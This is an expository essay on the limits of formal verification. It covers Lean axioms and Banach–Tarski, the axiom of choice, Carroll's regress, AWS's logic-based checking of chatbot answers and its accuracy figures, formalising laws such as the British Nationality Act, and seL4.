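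How much a person must read depends on the definitions behind the statement. Lean Compass, a tool by Yanahama and Sannai, starts from a theorem and removes everything that matters only to its proof. For one theorem about Brownian motion, this cut 227 declarations in the project to 14. For a version of Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, it cut 1,963 to 5. In a cryptography project made up largely of definitions, the reduction was between 11% and 51%. This approach assumes that Mathlib is right, and the counts don't measure how long each declaration takes to read.

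The reader's approval can also go out of date. Che and colleagues describe a small edit in Mathlib that changed the meaning of a definition without changing its text. The statements of 26 theorems used that definition. ProofPatch records the exact formal meaning that a reviewer approved, including the definitions behind it, and prompts a new review if that meaning changes.

People can check a short statement such as OpenAI's main theorem, although they still make mistakes. Comparing every lemma in a 166-page paper with its Lean counterpart takes far more work, much of which is unnecessary if the paper states exactly which results Lean has checked.

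A careful reader would also check the axioms. Venturim and colleagues listed the axioms used in the proofs they audited and found only Lean's three standard ones. One of these is a form of the axiom of choice, which some mathematicians have rejected.

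## The Banach–Tarski theorem: a valid proof from an axiom one may reject

In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to prove that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two solid balls of the original size by only rotating and sliding the pieces.

The proof is not in doubt, so anyone who rejects the theorem has to reject one of the assumptions it starts from. Daniel de Rauglaudre's *Formal Proof of Banach-Tarski Paradox* describes a version of about 11,000 lines that took him 265 days to write in the proof assistant Coq. Tilley (2026) announced a Lean version in January in *Banach-Tarski complete*. In May, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) added a version in a third proof assistant, written with some help from OpenAI's Codex and described in *The Banach–Tarski Paradox in Isabelle/HOL*.

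### How one ball becomes two

A ball without its centre consists of concentric spheres, and the same division works on all of them, so we need only consider one. Let x be a turn around a horizontal axis by the angle whose cosine is 1/3, about 70.5°, and let z be a turn by the same angle around the vertical axis. Their reverses are x⁻¹ and z⁻¹. No sequence of these turns brings the whole sphere back to its original position unless repeatedly cancelling adjacent turns that undo each other removes them all.

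Sequences of turns lead from any point to infinitely many others, and together these points form an orbit. The orbits don't overlap, and together they cover the sphere. We choose one starting point in each orbit and sort every other point by the last turn on the shortest route to it from its starting point. This gives five pieces: the set M of starting points, and the sets S(x), S(x⁻¹), S(z) and S(z⁻¹).

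Turning all of S(x⁻¹) by x cancels the last turn of every route, so a point reached by z and then x⁻¹ moves to the point reached by z alone. The remaining route can be empty or end in x⁻¹, z or z⁻¹, but not in x, because an x followed by x⁻¹ would already have cancelled. The turned piece therefore covers everything except S(x), and adding S(x) completes the sphere. S(z) and S(z⁻¹) make a second sphere in the same way, with M left over.

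The full proof also has to account for M, for the ball's centre, and for a set D of points that have more than one route. It handles D with a rotation that, each time it is repeated, carries D to a place that overlaps none of the earlier ones. Applying this rotation to D and all its later copies together moves each one into the next one's place and leaves D's own place empty. The sphere with D and the sphere without it therefore consist of the same pieces, arranged differently.

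The pieces cannot all have volumes, because rotating a piece would preserve its volume, and the total would have to equal the volume of both one ball and two balls. The pieces are infinitely fine scatters of points, so nobody could cut a physical object this way.

### The choice of starting points

The proof requires the axiom of choice to pick the starting points. Under this axiom, which Ernst Zermelo formulated in 1904, any collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each set.

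Choosing one element from each of finitely many nonempty sets doesn't require the axiom. Neither does choosing from infinitely many if there is a rule for picking, such as taking the smaller number from every pair of different real numbers. There is no obvious rule for the orbits. "Take the highest point" fails because most orbits contain points arbitrarily close to the north pole but not the pole itself, so they have no highest point. The axiom guarantees that a function picking one point from each orbit exists, but it doesn't specify which point the function picks.

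Coq's printed list of assumptions for this theorem has 28 entries. One is a version of the axiom of choice, which says that whenever a relation sorts things into groups, some function sends all the members of each group to the same representative. The others come from Coq's library of real numbers.

A sceptic can agree that every step follows and still reject the conclusion. Checking the proof again would only confirm what the sceptic already accepts. The sceptic can even argue that, because the steps are valid and the conclusion is absurd, the axiom of choice must be false. cp4space's *Banach-Tarski and the Axiom of Choice* replies that the theorem is "not paradoxical at all" and restates it as a fact about rearranging sets of points. That is a reasonable answer, but no proof checker can judge whether a conclusion is absurd.

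### What Gödel and Cohen proved

Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the other standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can neither refute nor prove the axiom of choice.

In the 1930s Gödel started from a universe of sets that satisfies the other axioms and kept only the sets that can be defined, stage by stage, from earlier ones. The smaller universe still satisfies those axioms, and it also satisfies choice, because its definitions can be put in order and one can pick from each nonempty set the member whose definition comes first. So if adding choice led to a contradiction, the other axioms would already lead to one.

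Cohen's 1963 result builds on Abraham Fraenkel's 1922 idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* sets out. Suppose there are infinitely many pairs of objects that no property can tell apart, and allow only sets that depend on finitely many of these objects. A choice function for the pairs would then not depend on either member of some pair, say *c* and *d*. Swapping *c* and *d* changes neither the function nor the pair, so the function's choice from that pair must stay the same. But the swap exchanges *c* and *d*, so the choice must also change, which means no such function can exist among the allowed sets. Fraenkel's objects were not ordinary sets, and Cohen needed a new method to get a similar result for sets of real numbers.

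Gödel showed that if the other axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain consistent when the axiom of choice is added. Cohen showed the same for the denial of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Gödel put the question of the axiom's soundness to rest, but he did so only in the sense of consistency. Since the axiom and its denial cannot both be true, this kind of consistency doesn't show that the axiom is true.

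### Reasons to accept choice and to refuse it

Zermelo thought the axiom of choice was self-evident. One argument for it starts with a collection of sets and removes members from each until only one remains. This is persuasive if we can picture the process as finished, but assuming that it can be finished is close to assuming the axiom.

The argument from usefulness is stronger. Mathematicians rely on the theorem that every vector space has a basis, a set of vectors from which every other vector can be built in exactly one way. This theorem is equivalent to the axiom of choice, so nobody can reject the axiom and keep the theorem in full generality. *The Axiom of Choice is obviously true, the well-ordering principle obviously false*, a forum post from December 2025, observes that nearly all working mathematicians now accept choice without much thought. Its title comes from an old joke. Under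 the well-ordering principle, any set can be put in an order in which every non-empty part has a first member, but nobody can describe such an order for the real numbers. The principle is equivalent to choice even though it seems much less obvious, so self-evidence is a poor guide here.

The early critics René Baire, Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue objected that a mathematical object exists only if someone can define it uniquely. By that standard, a function that nobody can describe does not exist, and neither do the pieces of the ball.

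Constructivists, who want a proof of existence to provide a way of finding the object, have a further reason. Choice implies the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false. They don't accept this law in general, because it lets a mathematician assert "*p* or not *p*" without being able to say which. The derivation, which Lean's textbook gives for any statement *p*, is short:

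1. Let *U* contain "true" and *V* contain "false". If *p* holds, let both sets contain "true" and "false".
2. Choose a member *u* of *U* and a member *v* of *V*.
3. Either *p* holds, or *u* is "true" and *v* is "false", so that they differ.
4. If *p* holds, *U* and *V* are the same set, so the function picks the same member from both.
5. So if *u* and *v* differ, *p* is false. Either way, *p* is true or false.

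Yet some constructivists accept a form of choice. Errett Bishop wrote that "a choice is implied by the very meaning of existence". If a proof that every set in a collection has a member must include a method for finding one, that method is the choice function. The two positions are compatible because a method works from a description, and may give different results for two descriptions of the same thing. "Human being" and "rational featherless biped" may describe the same creatures, but a method that counts words returns 2 for the first and 3 for the second, so the fourth step fails for such a method.

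### Lean's three axioms

Most Lean proofs rest on choice and two other axioms:

| Axiom | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `propext` | Two statements that imply each other are equal | "*n* is even" and "*n* + 1 is odd" |
| `Quot.sound` | When a relation is used to group things, related things become equal in the result | Grouping numbers by their remainder after division by 7 makes 4 and 11 equal |
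| `Classical.choice` | From a proof that a type has a member, we get a member | A point from each orbit |

The third axiom differs from the others because the proof it starts from contains no information about which member to return. Lean therefore cannot run a program that uses this axiom to compute its result. Lean's library derives the law of excluded middle from these axioms by the argument above, which needs `propext` and a consequence of `Quot.sound` to show that *U* and *V* are equal.

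A user can ask Lean which axioms a theorem depends on. Mickus and Petkevičius did this for their inequality about √(*ab*):

```
#print axioms am_gm
'am_gm' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

The command checks every theorem that the proof uses, so an author cannot hide an axiom in another file. It also reports `sorryAx`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Rubinstein's checks of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, found that it assumes only the same three axioms.

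The list shows the axioms that one proof uses, and the theorem may not need all of them. Standard set theory, for example, proves the inequality without choice. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, gives an even simpler case, in which a function that finds the next odd number comes with a proof that uses all three axioms. For Tilley's version of Banach–Tarski, the command would almost certainly print the same three names, although that theorem does depend on some form of choice. Robert Solovay showed that the other axioms cannot prove that sets without a volume exist. De Rauglaudre's Coq proof is more informative, because he used little automation and wanted to find out which axioms the theorem needs and why.

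A theorem can still have premises when its list of axioms is empty. Colboubrani (2025) gives 1 + 1 = 2 as a theorem that depends on no axioms in Lean. But David Sampson pointed out in reply to Boldt (2025), in *What can we prove*, that Lean's type system builds in much of what other systems state as axioms, such as that 0 exists and that each number has a next number.

Finally, the list does not say whether an axiom is any good. Lean accepts this:

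```
axiom bad_premise : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := bad_premise.elim
```

The second line is a valid inference, since anything follows from a falsehood. The axiom command would print `bad_premise`, and a reader would see from the name what was wrong. But according to Lean's manual, Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, and a bad axiom's name may not reveal the problem.

### A system cannot vouch for itself

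A formal system is consistent if its axioms never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, of 1931, shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes ordinary arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list.

A stronger system may be able to prove that a system is consistent, but then the same question arises about the stronger system. Lean's manual describes the three standard axioms as "known to be consistent", which can only mean that they are consistent if some other system is. For the details, a reply to Ho (2024), in *Consistency of choice + fun ext + prop ext axioms*, recommends Mario Carneiro's master's thesis, which interprets Lean in set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. The guarantee for con-leche, the verified checker, also assumes that set theory is consistent.

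Mathematicians have used these axioms for a century without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence that the axioms are consistent but not a proof. A consistency proof within the system would add little, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency.

Even a guarantee of consistency would not make the axioms true. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductivism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* gives an example based on Gödel's theorem: the axioms of arithmetic plus the claim that those axioms are inconsistent. If arithmetic is consistent, it cannot refute this claim, so the enlarged system is also consistent, even though the added axiom is false.

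### Achilles and the Tortoise

Axioms are not the only thing a reader has to accept. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagined a reader who grants the premises of an argument but not the step to its conclusion. The argument comes from Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

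The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept a premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later he is still writing down premises, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps.

Writing C in the notebook adds another sentence but doesn't supply the missing step. Somebody still has to infer the conclusion from the premises, however many sentences are on the list. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, say that nobody replied to Carroll's piece in his lifetime, though it is now a classic of the philosophy of logic.

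Lean's kernel stops the regress by applying a rule. Given a proof of A and a function that turns proofs of A into proofs of B, it accepts the function applied to the proof as a proof of B. An author could state this rule as a theorem, but using the theorem would require the same rule. Someone who rejected the rule would have no reason to trust the kernel, even if many other kernels accepted the same proof.

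Carroll also mentions a reader who accepts that Z follows from A and B but does not accept A and B. Similarly, a critic of Banach–Tarski accepts that the theorem follows from the axiom of choice but does not accept the axiom. The critic's position is more reasonable, because choice is much easier to doubt than A and B.

### "If these axioms, then this"

Both sides can agree that if the axiom of choice and the other axioms hold, then one ball can become two. Deductivism is the view that all of mathematics consists of conditional statements like this one. Bertrand Russell opened a 1903 book by defining pure mathematics as the class of propositions of the form "*p* implies *q*".

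This reading fits what a proof assistant checks, and it removes the need to explain how anyone knows the axioms are true. An author can include a disputed axiom as a hypothesis in the theorem itself. Mickus and Petkevičius allow full credit for a complete proof of "if H then C" when the original claim had that form. A constructivist could accept the conditional version of Banach–Tarski with few reservations, because its "if" includes the axiom of choice, which implies the law of excluded middle.

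But the conditional alone doesn't establish whether the ball can be doubled. To assert that it can, a person also has to accept the axioms. And if the axioms are inconsistent, the conditional is uninteresting, because "if these axioms, then 2 = 5" would also be true.

Deductivism also leaves some statements without a truth value. Gödel and Cohen showed that neither choice nor its denial follows from the other standard axioms, so if mathematical truth means following from those axioms, neither is true. Adding choice to the axioms makes it true by stipulation, but that would not persuade Borel. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem also implies that any such list of axioms, if consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, leaves other statements undecided.

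Applying theorems to the world is a further difficulty. Sider says in *Deductivism* that we could know a theorem to be true of the world if we found an interpretation that made its axioms true. Sider thinks this might work for geometry but raises a problem for arithmetic. One obstacle is that the axioms of arithmetic require infinitely many numbers, and it is unclear what in the physical world would serve as those numbers.

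Mathematicians can accept that a theorem follows from an axiom without ever settling whether the axiom is true. But a customer refused a phone contract needs to know whether the premise about her income is true, because if it is false, the decision is wrong even though it follows correctly from the premise.

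## Written rules turned into logic: formal checks outside mathematics

Amazon Web Services sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which checks a chatbot's answers against an organisation's written rules. It translates the rules and the answer into logic, and a solver works out whether the answer follows. The result is close to a small proof, but some of its premises are claims about people and events, which may be false or disputable.

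### From a staff handbook to a verdict

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the product's documentation, uses a rule about parental leave as an example. A customer uploads a staff handbook, and language models turn it into a list of variables and a set of formulas, together called a policy. One formula is:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

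The symbol `=>` means "if … then", and each operator comes before the things it applies to. In English, if an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, the employee is eligible for parental leave.

Suppose an employee writes that she is full-time, has been with the company for 18 months and would like to take parental leave. The chatbot replies that she is eligible. Several language models independently translate this exchange into premises and a claim, and the tool compares their translations. The claim then follows in six steps:

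1. She is full-time (from her message).
2. She has worked for 18 months (from her message).
3. 18 is greater than 12 (arithmetic).
4. She is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. Anyone who meets both conditions is eligible (from the policy).
6. She is eligible (from 4 and 5).

A solver usually establishes this by trying to make the claim false. It searches for values that fit the policy and her message but leave her ineligible. There are none, so the verdict is VALID, and the tool also returns the rule that supports it. With this one rule as the whole policy, other exchanges would get other verdicts:

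| Employee's message | Chatbot's answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Eligible | VALID | The answer follows |
| Full-time, 18 months | Not eligible | INVALID | The opposite follows |
| Full-time, 6 months | Not eligible | SATISFIABLE | Neither the answer nor its opposite follows |
| Full-time and also part-time | Eligible | IMPOSSIBLE | The message contradicts itself |

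The third row may surprise a manager, because the formula makes some people eligible without making everyone else ineligible. A chatbot that turns away someone with six months' service therefore goes beyond the formula. If the handbook's rule was intended to mean "only if", the policy needs another rule.

AWS's example also contains a small mismatch between the written rule and the formula. AWS recommends describing `tenureMonths` as the number of complete months worked. An employee who has worked for 12 months and three weeks has worked for more than 12 months but has only 12 complete months, so the formula does not cover her. To help customers find such errors, the tool produces a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from and scores how well they match.

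A VALID verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The tool might return VALID if no variable records whether a note is fake.

### A budget of $35.40

A solver is most useful when several rules interact. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Amazon's paper on the system, give the example of a park with these rules:

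- Admission is $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the fee in credits, which are worth $1 each and cost 60 cents, in multiples of five. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot says no. The calculation is:

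| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| What she spends before tax | $32.50 | $9 on credits + $23.13 = $32.13 |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

She can get in if she buys credits, so the chatbot's answer does not follow. The solver found this route, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both accepted the answer.

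But the result depends on what "final expense" means. In the table, the tax applies to the $32.13 she spends. If it applied to the $38.13 fee instead, a visit with credits would cost $35.94, and the chatbot would be right. The solver can do either calculation correctly, but only the park can say which one its rule meant.

### What the 99% measures

AWS launched the tool with a claim of "up to 99% verification accuracy", in AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). Three months later, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) changed this to "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Amazon's own paper gives a less flattering picture. An and colleagues tested the tool on questions about 59 documents, using policies that nobody had corrected by hand:

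| | Answer was correct | Answer was not correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tool approved it | 169 | 10 |
| Tool did not approve it | 962 | 548 |

The tool approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%, and 42.4% of all its decisions were right. The advertised figure seems to match what the paper calls soundness, the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, which is 1 − 10 ÷ 1,689, or 99.4%. By this measure, a tool would score 100% if it approved nothing and 67% if it approved everything. For someone reading an approved answer, a more useful figure is the share of approvals that were wrong, which was 10 of 179, or 5.6%.

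An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards a tool for withholding approval, and they report the other figures beside it. They argue that a wrong approval does more harm than a missed one, because a company can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to a member of staff. That is reasonable for a bank's chatbot. But the advantage over a simpler method was modest. When three language models judged the answers directly and had to agree, 7.6% of their approvals were wrong, and they approved 32.4% of the correct answers.

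Several hours of correcting the policy by hand improved results in a test of 62 items based on Ryanair's refund policy. Wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the number of correct answers recognised rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. The reviewers had used some of the test items while making corrections, so the gain may be smaller on new questions.

One error came from a general statement that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund. A later part of the document makes exceptions, including for passengers denied boarding. The tool had turned both parts into rules without exceptions, so it treated it as logically impossible for a passenger to be denied boarding. The reviewers also found that the policy offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it.

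Independent tests are scarce. *The cure?* (2025) describes a small one by the consultancy tecRacer, which used invented rules for insurance against mythical creatures. The rules cap cover at 50 zombies. In one run, the tool approved the answer that basic insurance does not cover 51 zombies, but in another it classified almost identical text as ambiguous. The test had too few questions to estimate an error rate, but it shows that the verdict can change with the translation into logic.

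### When "full-time" is disputed

Suppose the employee who wants parental leave has a contract for 30 hours a week but has worked 38 most weeks. The handbook does not define "full-time". She calls herself full-time, and the personnel department disagrees.

The six-step derivation is still valid, but its first line, which the tool took from her message, is in dispute. AWS suggests that a variable like `isFullTime` could include an instruction to set it to true when users mention being full-time or working full hours. With that instruction, the variable records what she wrote. If every translating model agrees on what she wrote, the tool reports a confidence of 1.0, even if her contract is part-time.

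The company could add a definition of full-time, such as at least 35 contracted hours. If she then gives her hours instead of calling herself full-time, the answer "you are eligible" becomes SATISFIABLE, because the leave rule no longer covers her. If the definition uses hours worked, the same answer is VALID. Both derivations would be logically correct, so somebody has to choose between the definitions by considering the purpose of the rule, how the company has applied it before and what employment law requires.

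The derivation still helps the two sides, because it shows exactly which line they disagree about. CK, the customer who was refused a phone contract, had no such derivation.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), also from AWS, proposes a way to identify doubtful cases. The system generates several formulas for one sentence, and a solver sorts them from strict to loose. The system then looks for the loosest formula that implies the sentence and the strictest formula that the sentence implies. In the "full-time" example, an employee who is contracted for 35 hours and works 35 hours would count as full-time on either reading, and one who meets neither condition would not count on either. The employee in the example falls between these cases, so a person should decide.

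The researchers tested this on cloud-security rules. In the 20 cases that experts judged, the system never chose a formula that allowed something the rule was meant to forbid. Choosing the most common formula led to that error in five of the 20, so agreement between translations does not prove that they are right. But the new method still needs a language model to judge how the formulas relate to the original sentence, and its guarantee holds only if that model never accepts anything wrongly. Among 152 further statements, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices, but they inspected only the cases that another model flagged.

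### British citizenship as a program

People were translating laws into logic long before language models could help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, wrote much of the 1981 Act in a form of Prolog, a programming language based on if-then rules. In standard Prolog notation, their first version of section 1(1) would look roughly like this:

```
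citizen(X) :-
    born_in_uk(X),
    birth_date(X, D),
    act_in_force(D),
    qualifying_parent(X, D).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". The Act must have taken effect by the date of birth, D, and a parent qualifies by being a British citizen or settled in the UK on that date.

Sergot and colleagues repeatedly had to revise their earlier rules when they reached later sections of the Act. For example, a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, but a child could become legitimate when the parents married. The program therefore had to record the date from which someone was a parent.

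Section 1(2) treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as a citizen "unless the contrary is shown". To apply this rule, the program treats whatever it cannot prove as false. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, discusses this approach in its summary of the work. The assumption suits abandoned infants, but elsewhere it can lead to a refusal because information is missing. A Prolog version of the leave rule would return "no" for the employee with six months' service, where AWS's tool leaves the question open.

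The Act also contains vague terms such as "good character". Sergot and colleagues had the program assume that these conditions held and state them in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character", which leaves someone else to judge Peter's character. Mathematicians do the same when they state a disputed axiom as a hypothesis of a theorem.

### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a rule against vehicles in a park to explain why such judgements are unavoidable. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) recounts, Hart thought that general words have a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt". A car is clearly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a bicycle or a toy car. In such cases there may be no single correct formula for the rule.

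The usual reply is that much routine law consists of clear cases. Citizenship under section 1(1) mostly depends on where and when someone was born and on the parents' status, and Sergot and colleagues found fewer ambiguities in the Act than they had expected. *Closing the Loop* adds that even if judges rely on moral and political theories to determine what a rule means, someone can formalise the rule once the judges have settled its meaning.

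This is a good defence of using logic for routine decisions, but someone still has to recognise which decisions are routine, because if a formula defines "vehicle" as anything with wheels, a ban on vehicles covers toy cars as well as lorries. Sergot and colleagues also chose an unusually favourable law. It was largely self-contained, and when they first formalised it in 1983, no court decisions had yet complicated it. They aimed only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases and did not claim to simulate legal reasoning.

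Comparing several formalisations can reveal doubtful cases that a drafter missed. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law as trees of yes-or-no conditions. Another model matched corresponding conditions, and a solver listed the combinations for which two trees gave different verdicts. If one tree defined "full-time" as at least 35 contracted hours and another as at least 35 hours worked, the solver would return an employee who met only one of these conditions.

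Trees with very similar structures still gave different results in many cases. The models were about evenly split on whether Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits a system that categorises people by race for law enforcement, and legal commentators disagree too. Some of the other differences may come from bad matching. Vernie and Grabmair could test only whether the matching was consistent, because experts would have to resolve the same ambiguities before they could produce a set of correct matches.

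Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a different check on Texas statutes. Their system translates a provision into logic, back into English and into logic again, then compares the two formulas. Agreement is some evidence that the translation is faithful. But if the first formula has "or" where the statute has "and", an accurate translation back into English will preserve the mistake, and the two formulas will match.

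### Software proved to match its specification

Programmers face the same problem when they prove that software works, because they need a formal statement of what it should do. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) notes that software requirements usually have no agreed formal version to compare a translation with. Its tool for medical-device software formalises each requirement repeatedly and uses disagreements between the resulting versions to find ambiguity.

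The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of its C code behave as a formal specification requires. The proof rules out whole classes of programming error, but not undesirable behavior that the specification permits.

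The proof also assumed that the compiler, some hand-written low-level code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but the hardware still had to be trusted. In 2018 researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, in which a program works out secret data from tiny differences in timing. A separate proof that seL4 keeps information confidential had left timing out of its model, so the attacks did not refute it, but they showed that real processors could leak information by a route it did not cover.

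Engineers can test an assumption about a processor by measurement, which they cannot do for the axiom of choice. They can identify which assumptions to test from the proof, but the tests are ordinary experiments and can miss cases where an assumption fails.

### Steps that cite a source

Even when nobody has turned the rules into formulas, a model can cite a passage of text for each step of its reasoning. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit such traces. A second model, the verifier, labels each step according to whether the cited passages support it, and a program derives the answer from only the supported steps.

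To test whether the cited passages matter, the researchers blank them out and ask the verifier again. Suppose a step claims 90% confidence. The verifier gives it a 60% chance of being supported with the passages visible and 5% with them blanked. The audit measures the distance between two probabilities *p* and *q* in bits:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log₂(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

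Moving from 5% to the claimed 90% takes 3.4 bits, but the passages supply only 1.7, so the audit flags the step.

This calculation adds less than it seems to. When the claimed confidence and the verifier's probability with the passages are both higher than its probability without them, a step passes exactly when the verifier's probability with the passages is at least as high as the claim. A step that claims 90% would pass if the verifier gave it 92% with the passages and 85% without them, even though the passages made little difference.

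On reading-comprehension questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 83.3% of the time when its trace passed the audit and 61.5% when it did not, though only 21.1% of traces passed. Karim and colleagues accept that a model could write a supported trace after reaching its answer another way, so passing the audit does not establish that the trace is faithful.

Formal checks also don't establish that the source is true. If a company has replaced its handbook, a trace that cites the old one for the 12-month rule can pass every check and still give the employee the wrong answer. To find that mistake, somebody has to look outside the documents the model received.

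### Should every employee get paid parental leave?

A company can look up its current handbook, but a political disagreement may have no such reference. Consider an argument for a law on parental leave:

- A1: Governments should require all employers to provide any benefit that does more good than harm.
- A2: Paid parental leave for every employee does more good than harm.
- A3: Governments should therefore require all employers to provide it.

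An opponent can reply with another argument:

- B1: Governments should not require any employer to provide a benefit that it has not agreed to provide.
- B2: Some employers have not agreed to provide paid parental leave.
- B3: Governments should therefore not require all employers to provide it.

Both arguments are valid, and a proof assistant would accept formal versions of both. A solver given all four premises together would report a contradiction. This result is useful because it shows that nobody can consistently accept all four, but it does not show which premise to give up.

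A survey of employers would settle B2, and economists can study how paid leave affects hiring or children's health, which bears on A2. But somebody still has to weigh a parent's months with a newborn against the cost to a small firm. No survey could establish A1 or B1, because they concern what governments may require of people.

Stating the arguments formally can also distort them. Few people would accept A1 or B1 without exceptions. If A1 applied only "usually", A3 would no longer follow, so for a valid derivation an advocate has to assert more than she believes or list every exception in advance. The two sides may most need to discuss those exceptions, such as very small firms or benefits that few employees want.

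The employee with the 30-hour contract can take her case to a tribunal, which has the authority to decide what "full-time" means for her. A parliament can likewise decide whether the law will require paid leave, but its vote gives an opponent no reason to believe A1.
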